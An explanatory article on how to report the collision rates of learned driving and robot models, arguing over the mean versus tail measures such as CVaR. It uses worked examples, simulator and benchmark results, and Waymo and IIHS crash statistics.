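# Reporting the distribution of collision rates, not only the mean, when comparing learned driving and robot models

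## What a per-trajectory collision rate is, and how two models can share an average

A learned driving model is a neural network that takes in the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around a car, along with the car's own speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration command, often ten times a second. Engineers train these models on recordings of human driving, by trial and error in simulation, or both. Learned robot models work similarly, but output wheel or joint commands. Researchers run a model through a set of test situations and count how often it hits something. They usually report a single figure, the mean collision rate, and use it to rank models and training methods.

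The mean hides differences between test situations, which range from a straight empty road to a left turn across oncoming traffic. Two models can have the same mean even if one has collisions spread thinly over the whole test and the other crashes repeatedly in a few places. Researchers disagree about what to report so that readers can tell the two apart, partly because "collision rate" has several meanings.

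### Scenarios, rollouts and simulated traffic

A scenario is one test situation, in driving research usually the start of a recorded trajectory. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator built on more than 100,000 nine-second snippets of real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The simulator places every car, cyclist and pedestrian according to the first second of the recording. The model then controls one car, the ego vehicle, for the remaining eight seconds, or 80 time steps. Each complete run is called a rollout.

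In closed-loop testing, the model's commands move the car during each rollout, so the model has to handle the situations its own driving creates. In open-loop testing, researchers only compare the model's proposed path with the recorded one, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, tested two planners both ways. Only the closed-loop tests could reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because in open-loop tests the recording determines how far the car travels.

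Someone also has to decide what the other road users do. The simplest choice is log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the model brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. The alternative is reactive traffic, commonly controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration from the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan driving benchmark, applies IDM to vehicles but not to pedestrians and cyclists, which it describes as too hard to model. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) argues that replayed traffic heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are and that IDM traffic is too accommodating.

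The choice of test traffic can change a collision rate almost fourfold. A planner that Fu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in replayed traffic collided in 8.67% of test episodes with replayed traffic and 4.91% with IDM traffic. A planner trained in IDM traffic collided in 6.50% of episodes with IDM traffic and 25.15% with replayed traffic, probably because IDM cars always stop for it, so it had little incentive to learn to avoid them.

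Reactive traffic does not always produce a lower collision rate than log replay. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a single planner on a set of hard scenarios and measured a collision rate of 1.53% with log replay, 2.33% with IDM traffic and 1.45% with reactive agents that had learned from data. It attributes the high IDM rate to the fact that an IDM car attends only to the vehicle ahead and responds late to anything coming from the side. *CaRL* (2025) scored planners in both replayed and IDM traffic, and those that had learned by imitating human drivers had trouble adapting to the IDM cars. A collision rate therefore depends on the simulated traffic as well as the model, and two models are comparable only if they faced the same traffic.

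### What "collision rate" counts

Suppose a researcher runs one model $n$ times from the start of scenario $i$, and it hits something in $k_i$ of those rollouts. The per-trajectory collision rate is the share of rollouts with a collision, and the mean collision rate averages it over all $N$ scenarios in the test set:

$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

Repeating a scenario is only useful if the rollouts can differ. They can when the simulated traffic has a random element, or when the model samples its commands from a probability distribution, as the agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) do. A model without randomness, in replayed traffic, drives the same rollout every time, so its collision rate on any scenario is either 0 or 100%. Entrants in the competition that Montali and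 colleagues ran submit 32 rollouts of every scenario. These could be used to compute a per-trajectory rate, but Montali and colleagues used them to estimate the probability that each entrant's model assigns to the events that really happened.

Much published work means something different by the term. In *Waymax*, it is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle's outline, seen from above, overlaps another object's at any time step. With one rollout per scenario, this is still a fair estimate of the mean, but it records only a single hit or miss for each $p_i$. Small errors in the recorded positions and outlines also keep the rate above zero, so even human drivers' recorded trajectories score 0.61%. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) still lists that figure as the reference for its own models.

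*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) shows that the choice of denominator can change which system ranks higher. It presents a system that writes test scenarios meant to make a car crash, so a higher score is better. A collision occurred in 90.79% of its scenarios, against 79.09% for a rival called PAFOT, but PAFOT produced more collisions per hour of simulator time, at about 179.

Other definitions divide by the number of time steps. The software library robometric_frame divides the number of colliding steps by the total number of steps, pooled across trajectories. In an example from its documentation, a robot's path has four points, one of them 0.2 units from a wall. The collision threshold is 0.5 units, so the rate is 0.25, although the robot never touches the wall. *ReactDrive* (2026), whose model generates video of the road ahead, uses the percentage of sampled frames in which a detected vehicle overlaps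 the region immediately in front of the car.

Another group of measures counts road users. Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, report the percentage of predicted pedestrian paths that collide with one another. This rate depends on the radius they assume for a person, and would be zero at a radius of zero. For two of their datasets they chose 20 centimetres because it brings the rate for real pedestrians close to zero.

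Cornelisse and colleagues, whose model drives every car in a scenario, calculate the percentage of cars that collide in each scenario, then average those percentages. This gives one crashed car more weight in a scenario with two cars than in one with ten, so they also calculate the percentage across all cars in the dataset. On its training scenarios, the model has a collision rate of 0.38% by the first method and 0.26% by the second. The rate rises to 0.5% when they exclude cars that start right next to their goals and hardly need to move.

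Tests on long routes tend to report collisions per unit of distance. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 1.63 vehicle-to-vehicle collisions per kilometre for an existing model on one set of simulated routes and 1.21 on another. Crash statistics for human drivers also use distance. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

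An invented rollout illustrates how much these measures differ. It has 80 time steps and ten vehicles. The ego vehicle travels 80 metres and touches one other car for four time steps.

| Measure | Score of this rollout | Does it give a rate for each trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios with a collision | 100% (1 of 1) | Yes, once the tester repeats the scenario and counts rollouts |
| Share of time steps in contact | 5% (4 of 80) | It gives a number, but one that depends on how long the contact lasts |
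| Share of vehicles that collide | 20% (2 of 10) | It gives a number, but for how many vehicles crash in one run |
| Collisions per distance | 12.5 per km | It gives a number, but one that can exceed 1 and is not a probability |

Counting rollouts is therefore the only one of these methods that estimates how likely a model is to crash in a given situation. But a model can bring its rate down to zero by never moving, as Montali and colleagues point out for collision rates in general. A fair comparison therefore requires models that make similar progress.

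### Two models with the same mean

Imagine two models, A and B, that make equal progress in the same simulated traffic. A has a per-trajectory collision rate of 0.5% on 90% of scenarios and 5.5% on the other 10%. B has a rate of 0.4% on 99% of scenarios and 60.4% on the last 1%. Their means are

$$\bar{p}_A = 0.90 \times 0.5\% + 0.10 \times 5.5\% = 0.45\% + 0.55\% = 1\%,$$

$$\bar{p}_B = 0.99 \times 0.4\% + 0.01 \times 60.4\% = 0.396\% + 0.604\% = 1\%.$$

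Collision rates are easier to picture as numbers of crashes. Suppose the test has 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 rollouts each, without the sampling noise of a real test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the easier scenarios | 4,500 (900 scenarios, 5 each) | 3,960 (990 scenarios, 4 each) |
| Crashes on the harder scenarios | 5,500 (100 scenarios, 55 each) | 6,040 (10 scenarios, 604 each) |
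| All crashes in a million rollouts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean collision rate | 1% | 1% |
| Median rate | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 95th percentile | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 99th percentile | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 99.5th percentile | 5.5% | 60.4% |

B is safer than A on 990 of the 1,000 scenarios, no matter which scenarios are hardest for A, because A's collision rate is at least 0.5% on every scenario. On most of these 990, B's rate is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. On the other ten, B crashes more than half the time. A researcher who ran each scenario only once would expect about ten crashes from either model and would have little chance of noticing any difference.

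The tail of a model's results is the small share of scenarios on which its collision rate is highest, and the analyst chooses how small. For B, the natural cutoff is the worst 1% of scenarios, which account for about 60% of its crashes. A's worst 10% account for 55% of its crashes.

A quantile is the collision rate that a given share of scenarios do not exceed. For the median that share is half, and for the 95th percentile it is 95%. In the table, B has a lower rate than A at the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, because all of B's bad scenarios lie beyond the 99th percentile. But at the 99.5th percentile, B's rate is eleven times A's.

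A cumulative distribution shows every quantile. For each collision rate $x$, it gives the share of scenarios whose rate is at most $x$. A's curve is zero below 0.5%, jumps to 0.90 there, and stays flat until it reaches 1 at 5.5%. B's curve jumps to 0.99 at 0.4% and stays flat until it reaches 1 at 60.4%. A density plot is a smoothed histogram of the same rates, and it is higher where rates are more common. A would have a tall peak at 0.5% and a lower one at 5.5%. B would have a very tall peak near zero and a bump far to the right with a hundredth of the total area, which is easy to miss unless the axes are chosen to show it.

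Many papers print a number after a ± sign next to the mean, and that number can measure different things. Cornelisse and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.44% ± 3.17 on 10,000 test scenarios. The 3.17 is the standard deviation across scenarios, the typical distance of a single scenario's rate from the mean, and it is about seven times the mean. (Their rates are shares of cars, so one crash among ten cars gives a scenario a rate of 10%.) By the same measure, A would have 1% ± 1.5 and B 1% ± 6.0. Fu and colleagues report 8.67% ± 0.97, where 0.97 is the spread among the mean rates of three copies of the same planner, each trained from a different random start, or training seed. If the means agreed equally well from seed to seed, this spread would be no larger for a method that yields models like B than for one that yields models like A.

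Researchers hold four main views on what a comparison of A and B should report. Some would report the mean collision rate, which counts every crash equally wherever in the test it happens. Others want a single number for the tail, such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average collision rate over a chosen worst share of scenarios. A third group would show the whole distribution, as a density plot or a cumulative curve, without singling out any part beforehand. A fourth would compare the two models scenario by scenario and identify the situations in which each one crashes.

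## The case for the mean collision rate

Multiply the mean collision rate by the amount of driving and the result is the number of crashes to expect. No quantile or tail measure can do this. Suppose a car in service meets $M$ situations, and a share $w_i$ of them resemble test scenario $i$, on which its collision rate is $p_i$. Then

$$\text{expected collisions} = M \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p_i .$$

If every scenario is as common on the road as in the test set, each $w_i$ equals $1/N$ and the expected number of collisions is $M\bar{p}$. This number doesn't depend on how unevenly the collisions are distributed across scenarios, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A city would therefore expect the same number of crashes from model A as from model B.

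The mean includes B's bad scenarios, which contribute 0.604 of its 1 percentage point, and weights every crash equally. Suppose engineers retrain B so that its collision rate on the worst 1% of scenarios halves to 30.2%, while its rate on all the others rises from 0.4% to 1%. Anyone who looked only at the worst 1% would call this a great improvement, but the mean would have risen from 1% to 1.292%, which is 2,920 more crashes in every million situations.

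### Rare faults and common faults

The same reasoning applies to finding and fixing faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) measures safety as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use, which is a mean weighted by exposure. The paper compares two ways of testing. In mile-based testing, the car meets situations as often as they naturally occur. Scenario-based testing divides driving into kinds of situation and tests each kind deliberately, usually emphasizing dangerous ones.

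Scenario-based testing may well find more faults, but Zhao and colleagues point out that fixing them doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing a thousand of these prevents as many failures as removing a single "5-year bug".

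They quantify the trade-off with a model in which a car has one fault. The fault causes failure in a share $q$ of real situations, and engineers remove it completely the first time a test exposes it. After $t$ tests drawn from normal driving, the expected failure rate is $q(1-q)^t$, the original rate times the chance that every test missed the fault. If testers instead run $t_i$ tests on each kind of situation $i$, and each of those tests exposes the fault with probability $d_i$, the expected rate is $q\prod_i(1-d_i)^{t_i}$.

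Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests and recognises 50 kinds of situation, so scenario-based testing gives each kind 20 tests. Suppose also that the fault affects only one kind, where it causes failure a tenth of the time.

| How common the affected kind is in real driving | Failure rate before testing | Expected rate after 1,000 mile-based tests | Expected rate after 20 tests of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
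| 0.1% of situations | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| 20% of situations | 2% | practically 0 | 0.24% |

Scenario-based testing is much better at catching the rare fault, but the gain is only 0.008 percentage points. It also has a 12% chance of missing the common fault, a loss of 0.24 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. With equal numbers of tests for each kind, scenario-based testing is better when the affected kind is much rarer in use than its share of the tests, and worse when it is much more common.

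This is a good argument against working on situations that hardly ever occur on the road, but it doesn't apply to fixing B's tail, which causes most of B's crashes. If the test matches real driving, an engineer guided only by the mean would fix that tail first.

### How a robotaxi company uses the mean

Companies with cars on the road can compare average crash rates directly. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage for five metropolitan areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with a benchmark built from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas.

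| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Fewer crashes than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The last column assumes that harm can be added up across crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "These percentages describe a rate, but what they add up to is people." For injury crashes, the difference of 3.10 per million miles, multiplied by 271.3 million miles, comes to 841 crashes. In a September 2026 post, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have injured at least one person.

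An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates of police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

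Even this average took a lot of work, because human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, whereas self-driving companies had to report very minor ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. The 68% also averages over cities with quite different results. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, it was 4% higher.

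### Why it is cheapest to run each scenario once

The mean can also be estimated with relatively few rollouts. A researcher with a fixed number of rollouts has to choose between running many scenarios once each and running fewer scenarios several times each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) works out the consequences of this choice for tests of AI agents that either complete a task or fail, and the same mathematics applies to cars that either crash or don't.

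Let $p$ be the model's true collision rate on a scenario drawn at random. The researcher draws $N$ scenarios independently and runs each one $n$ times. Chance enters twice, through which scenarios end up in the test and through what happens in each rollout. On a scenario with true rate $p$, the measured rate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Adding the variance between scenarios and averaging over all $N$ gives

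$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{measured mean}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{Nn} .$$

With a fixed budget of $Nn$ rollouts, repeating scenarios does not change the part of the variance that comes from the rollouts, but it leaves room for fewer scenarios, which increases $\mathrm{Var}(p)/N$. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, prove the corresponding result for repeated questions to a language model. If only rollouts count against the budget, the best number per question is one.

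The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With 10,000 rollouts, models A and B have the following standard errors.

| Rollouts per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.12 points | 0.28 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.18 points | 0.60 points |

With one rollout per scenario, the two parts of the variance sum to $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/N$, which depends only on the mean, so the variance is the same for A and B. With 20 rollouts per scenario, the same number of rollouts covers only 500 scenarios, including on average five on which B does badly. Each of these adds 0.12 percentage points to B's measured mean. If the sample includes three, the mean will be near 0.76%, and if it includes seven, it will be near 1.24%. Getting B's standard error back down to 0.10 points at 20 rollouts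 per scenario would take about 78,000 rollouts.

Researchers commonly miss this loss of precision because they treat all 10,000 rollouts as independent. The calculated standard error is then 0.10 points for every row of the table. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake made the standard error almost three times too small.

Repeats are worthwhile in some circumstances. A new scenario may cost something in itself, for example if someone has to build the scene or check the recording. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that the best number of rollouts is then

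$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}} ,$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of adding a scenario and $c_r$ the cost of a rollout. If a scenario costs as much as ten rollouts, the best number is about 21 for A but only 4 for B, whose scenarios differ far more from one another.

The other exception is when the question is only how a model does on the particular scenarios in the test set. The $\mathrm{Var}(p)/N$ term then drops out, and more rollouts always help. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6, has a fixed set of 42 tasks. It runs the 23 most variable tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one, for 111 episodes. The overall score varied less than when every task ran three times, which took 126 episodes.

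Outside these cases, running each scenario once is the efficient choice if only the mean is needed, but it cannot show whether a model crashes repeatedly in the same scenarios.

### What the argument takes for granted

The forecast $M\bar{p}$ is right only if the test matches real exposure. A fleet's mileage matches the driving the fleet already does, but a simulated test set with extra left turns and jaywalkers does not match real driving unless the tester reweights the scenarios. Exposure must also match when comparing a fleet with human drivers. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results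 may not carry over to other roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that only a few companies publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for the others.

The mean also gives every collision the same weight, although some are worse than others. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Such a crash usually leaves dents and scratches.

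Calculating a separate mean for each level of severity, as Waymo does, solves this problem. Suppose that one in ten of B's crashes on its hard scenarios injures someone, because they happen at high speed, compared with one in a hundred of its other crashes and of all A's crashes. In a million rollouts, A then causes 100 injury crashes and B about 644. The overall means are still identical, but the mean rates of injury crashes are 0.010% for A and 0.064% for B, which shows the difference without a tail measure.

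Severity figures need careful interpretation, though. Jang compared police-reported crashes of human drivers with crashes of driverless cars and found that 66% of the human crashes involved an injury, against 28% of the driverless ones. The gap shrank by about 42% when Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a real benefit but not evidence that its crashes are less severe. Towing is an even worse measure of severity, because operators tow their own vehicles after minor damage that a human driver would ignore.

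Splitting crashes by severity also leaves few in the worst categories. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its website lists as a 100% reduction. A fleet with the human rate of 0.22 per million miles would average 1.9 such crashes over that distance, but would have none about 15% of the time. The figure for all five areas together is much more reliable, because it compares about three serious-injury crashes with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

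The remaining assumption is that it doesn't matter who bears the risk. Separate means for different groups help here too. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its overall improvement does not come at the expense of people outside cars. But a group mean can hide a few people at very high risk. If B's hard scenarios all occur at a few junctions, the people who use those junctions every day face most of the danger, while everyone else is slightly safer than with A. A defender of the mean can reply that switching to A would only move the same number of crashes onto other people. Those who still prefer A, because they think no one should face a 60% chance of a crash, need a measure that treats the worst scenarios differently.

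## The case for one number that describes the worst scenarios

Regulators have to approve or reject a driving model, and engineers have to choose between versions. Both decisions are easiest with a single number that can be ranked and compared with a limit. Supporters of the mean make this argument, and some researchers accept it but want the number to come from the tail of the distribution, where collision rates are highest.

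Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit money to cover damage their robots may cause. An agency indifferent to risk would ask for the average cost of that damage, while an extremely cautious one would ask for the highest possible cost. But a car that had to avoid any possibility of a crash could never be driven, so Majumdar and Pavone look for sensible measures of risk between these extremes.

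### Quantile, CVaR and maximum

Let $F(x)$ be the cumulative distribution of a model's per-trajectory collision rates, and let $\alpha$ be the share of scenarios that count as the worst. The $1-\alpha$ quantile of $F$, known in finance as value at risk, is the collision rate at which the worst share begins.

$$q_{1-\alpha} = \min\{x : F(x) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of all the quantiles from there up:

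$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u \, du$$

In a test with $N$ equally weighted scenarios, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean collision rate of the worst $\alpha N$ scenarios. If $\alpha N$ isn't a whole number, the scenario on the boundary counts in part, following a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) derived for financial losses in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. With 25 scenarios and $\alpha = 10\%$, the two worst count in full and the third counts as half a scenario. CVaR equals the mean over all scenarios when $\alpha$ is 100%, and the rate on the single worst scenario when $\alpha$ is $1/N$ or less.

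Papers label the same level in two ways. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses 0.9 for the worst 10% of episodes and notes that other work uses 0.1. Writing "the worst 10%" avoids this confusion.

For model B, the worst 10% consists of the 1% of scenarios with a rate of 60.4% and another 9% with a rate of 0.4%:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(B) = \frac{1 \times 60.4\% + 9 \times 0.4\%}{10} = 6.4\%$$

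The table also includes the retrained version of B from the discussion of the mean. Its collision rate is 30.2% on the worst 1% of scenarios and 1% on the rest.

| Measure | A | B | B after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 1.29% |
| 95th percentile | 5.5% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 99.5th percentile | 5.5% | 60.4% | 30.2% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 5.5% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
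| CVaR, worst 1% | 5.5% | 60.4% | 30.2% |
| Maximum | 5.5% | 60.4% | 30.2% |

### Why CVaR is the usual choice

A quantile does not depend on how high the rates above it are. Even if B crashed in every rollout of its hard scenarios, its 95th percentile would still be 0.4%.

Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The 70th percentile is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so anyone comparing them by that percentile would choose the second, despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. CVaR over the worst 30% of outcomes is lower for the first controller, so anyone using it would choose the first.

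A quantile can also jump when the level changes slightly. B's collision rate is 0.4% at the 99th percentile and 60.4% just above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR always changes continuously with the level. B's CVaR is 60.4% over the worst 1% of scenarios and 54.9% over the worst 1.1%.

Majumdar and Pavone also list six axioms that they think any sensible risk measure should satisfy. For example, if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, it must count as at least as risky. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but the quantile violates subadditivity, which requires that the deposit for two robots together never exceed the sum of their separate deposits.

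Suppose each of two robots independently has a 4% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The 95th percentile of the cost is zero for either robot, so an agency using that percentile would ask for no deposit. But the chance that at least one robot causes damage is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the pair is $100,000. The average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes is $80,000 for each robot and $103,200 for the pair, which is less than the $160,000 sum of the separate averages. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk, which is a percentile of losses, with CVaR, which is the average over the worst outcomes, in its guidelines on market risk.

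A low CVaR also guarantees a low value at risk, which is the quantile itself, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. If a model's CVaR over the worst 10% of scenarios is at most 6%, its collision rate is at most 6% on at least 90% of scenarios.

The maximum also satisfies the axioms, but it depends on a single scenario. *RCSP* (2026), which presents a method for steering robots among moving obstacles, rejects it as a planning criterion because one extreme or noisy simulated future can make a robot brake or take a long detour. When the maximum is used as a test result, adding scenarios can raise it but never lower it, so developers can get a better result by testing less. For example, a test of 50 random scenarios has a 61% chance of including none of B's hard ones, in which case B's maximum is 0.4%.

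The six axioms are a reason to avoid the quantile, but the mean satisfies them too, so preferring CVaR to the mean requires a separate argument.

### How the level can decide the winner

A and B have equal means, but B's CVaR is higher at every level below 100%. The gap is 54.9 percentage points over the worst 1% of scenarios and 0.9 points over the worst 10%. The ranking of A and the retrained B, however, depends on the level. A is safer over the worst 5% and on the mean, but the retrained B is safer over the worst 10%.

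A researcher who sees the results before choosing the CVaR level can therefore pick the winner. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) gave their reliability measures few adjustable settings because researchers can tune settings until the results look favourable. They recommend stating the remaining settings and using the same ones for every method. For CVaR, that means fixing the level before the test.

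A tester can also combine CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying the six axioms is a weighted average of such CVaRs. Giving equal weight to the overall mean and the mean of the worst 1% of scenarios yields 3.25% for A, 30.7% for B and 15.7% for the retrained B. The tester then has to justify the weights.

A limit on CVaR brings a further choice. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, scores a planned path by how far its risk exceeds a limit:

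$$\text{score} = \max\{\text{risk} - \text{limit},\ 0\}$$

That rule treats all paths below the limit as equally acceptable, so less important rules, such as comfort, decide between them. If the method were applied to whole models, a limit of 10% on the worst 10% of scenarios would pass all three, and a limit of 6% would reject only the original B.

### Why spread might matter when the means are equal

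Spread matters partly because some people meet the same hard scenario every day. Someone who passes through one of B's hard scenarios ten times should expect about six crashes, compared with at most 0.55 with A. Many people would reject a policy that puts a few people in such danger, even if the total number of crashes stayed the same.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Under one of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, diversification brings no benefit when two robots' costs always rise and fall together. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet one test situation a day, A and B would both cause about ten crashes a day if the situations were independent, and more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. But all the cars could meet the same situation on the same day, for example because a storm covers the whole city.

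| | Ordinary days | Bad days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet running A | 5 crashes | 55 crashes, one day in 10 | 10 |
| Fleet running B | 4 crashes | 604 crashes, one day in 100 | 10 |

Ambulances and hospitals might cope with 55 crashes in a day but not with 604. In that case, harm grows faster than the number of crashes, so B does more harm overall despite having the same mean. How much this matters depends on how often the hard scenarios affect many cars at once.

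Even someone who cares only about the total number of crashes has a reason to look at the tail, because the test may misrepresent exposure, or how often each scenario occurs on the road. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem under which any measure satisfying the first four of their axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 10%, the set contains every distribution in which no scenario is more than ten times as common as in the test. If B's hard scenarios made up 10% of real driving instead of 1%, its mean collision rate would be $0.10 \times 60.4\% + 0.90 \times 0.4\% = 6.4\%$, which equals its CVaR. Under the same limit, A's mean could rise to 5.5% at most. Testers can therefore choose the CVaR level according to how wrong their exposure figures could be.

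However, an operator may be able to avoid concentrated risk. If the operator can recognise the worst 1% of scenarios in advance and keep the car out of them, B's mean collision rate falls to 0.4% and A's only to 0.95%. B is then the better choice, so the case against B is strongest when nobody knows which scenarios are hard for it.

### Why CVaR needs repeated rollouts

When a tester runs each scenario once, every measured rate is either 0 or 100%. If the share of scenarios with a crash is smaller than $\alpha$, the worst share includes all of them, and

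$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{\bar{p}}{\alpha} .$$

With one rollout per scenario, each scenario's measured collision rate is either 0 or 1, so CVaR is just the mean on a different scale. If A and B both have a measured mean of 1%, both have a CVaR of 10% over the worst 10% of scenarios. The same holds for any deterministic model in replayed traffic, however often the scenarios are repeated. To separate A from B, the tester has to repeat each scenario enough times to tell a high collision rate from bad luck, which is an inefficient way to estimate the mean.

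CVaR is more informative about single runs when their outcomes vary in size, as injuries and repair bills do. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) calls CVaR indispensable for preventing severe outcomes, but considers it irrelevant to its own planner, which is meant mainly to avoid collisions altogether. It also warns that CVaR may take too long to compute in a moving vehicle.

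### What robot and driving studies report

Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, has had tail measures since at least 2019. Chan and colleagues proposed several ways to calculate CVaR, including across the final scores of separate training runs and across repeated rollouts of one trained model. Their scores are rewards, so the bad tail is the low end of the distribution. They compared five training methods on simulated movement tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each trained model. The two methods with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on measures of reliability after training.

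*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses CVaR as a pass-fail test. It tests methods designed to keep a robot's average safety cost within a budget of 25 per episode. An episode's cost is the number of safety violations recorded over up to 1,000 time steps. A model is "tail-safe" if its worst 10% of episodes also average no more than 25. The results on a navigation task called PointGoal1 were as follows.

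| Training method | Reward for doing the task | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only method within the budget on average, but three methods with more than twice its mean cost have lighter tails. CPO also hardly does the task. The differences between the tails of CPO and FOCOPS are small given that each method had three training runs and each run's tail, the worst 10%, is ten episodes. Each episode had a new layout, so the tail reflects both difficult layouts and bad luck.

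No method came close to passing. When Tetteh and Fleming trained models with stricter limits, including some on CVaR itself, the reward fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. Several methods did meet the limit and still earn a high reward on two simulated running and hopping tasks. A regulator who set a tail limit without checking what was achievable might therefore approve only robots that do nothing useful.

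Driving research uses CVaR mostly inside the planner, to choose the car's next move. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) predicts each candidate path's outcome under several possible futures, then lowers the path's score if the worst outcomes are much worse than the average. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) includes as a baseline a CVaR planner, which is a compromise between planning for the average prediction and planning for the worst.

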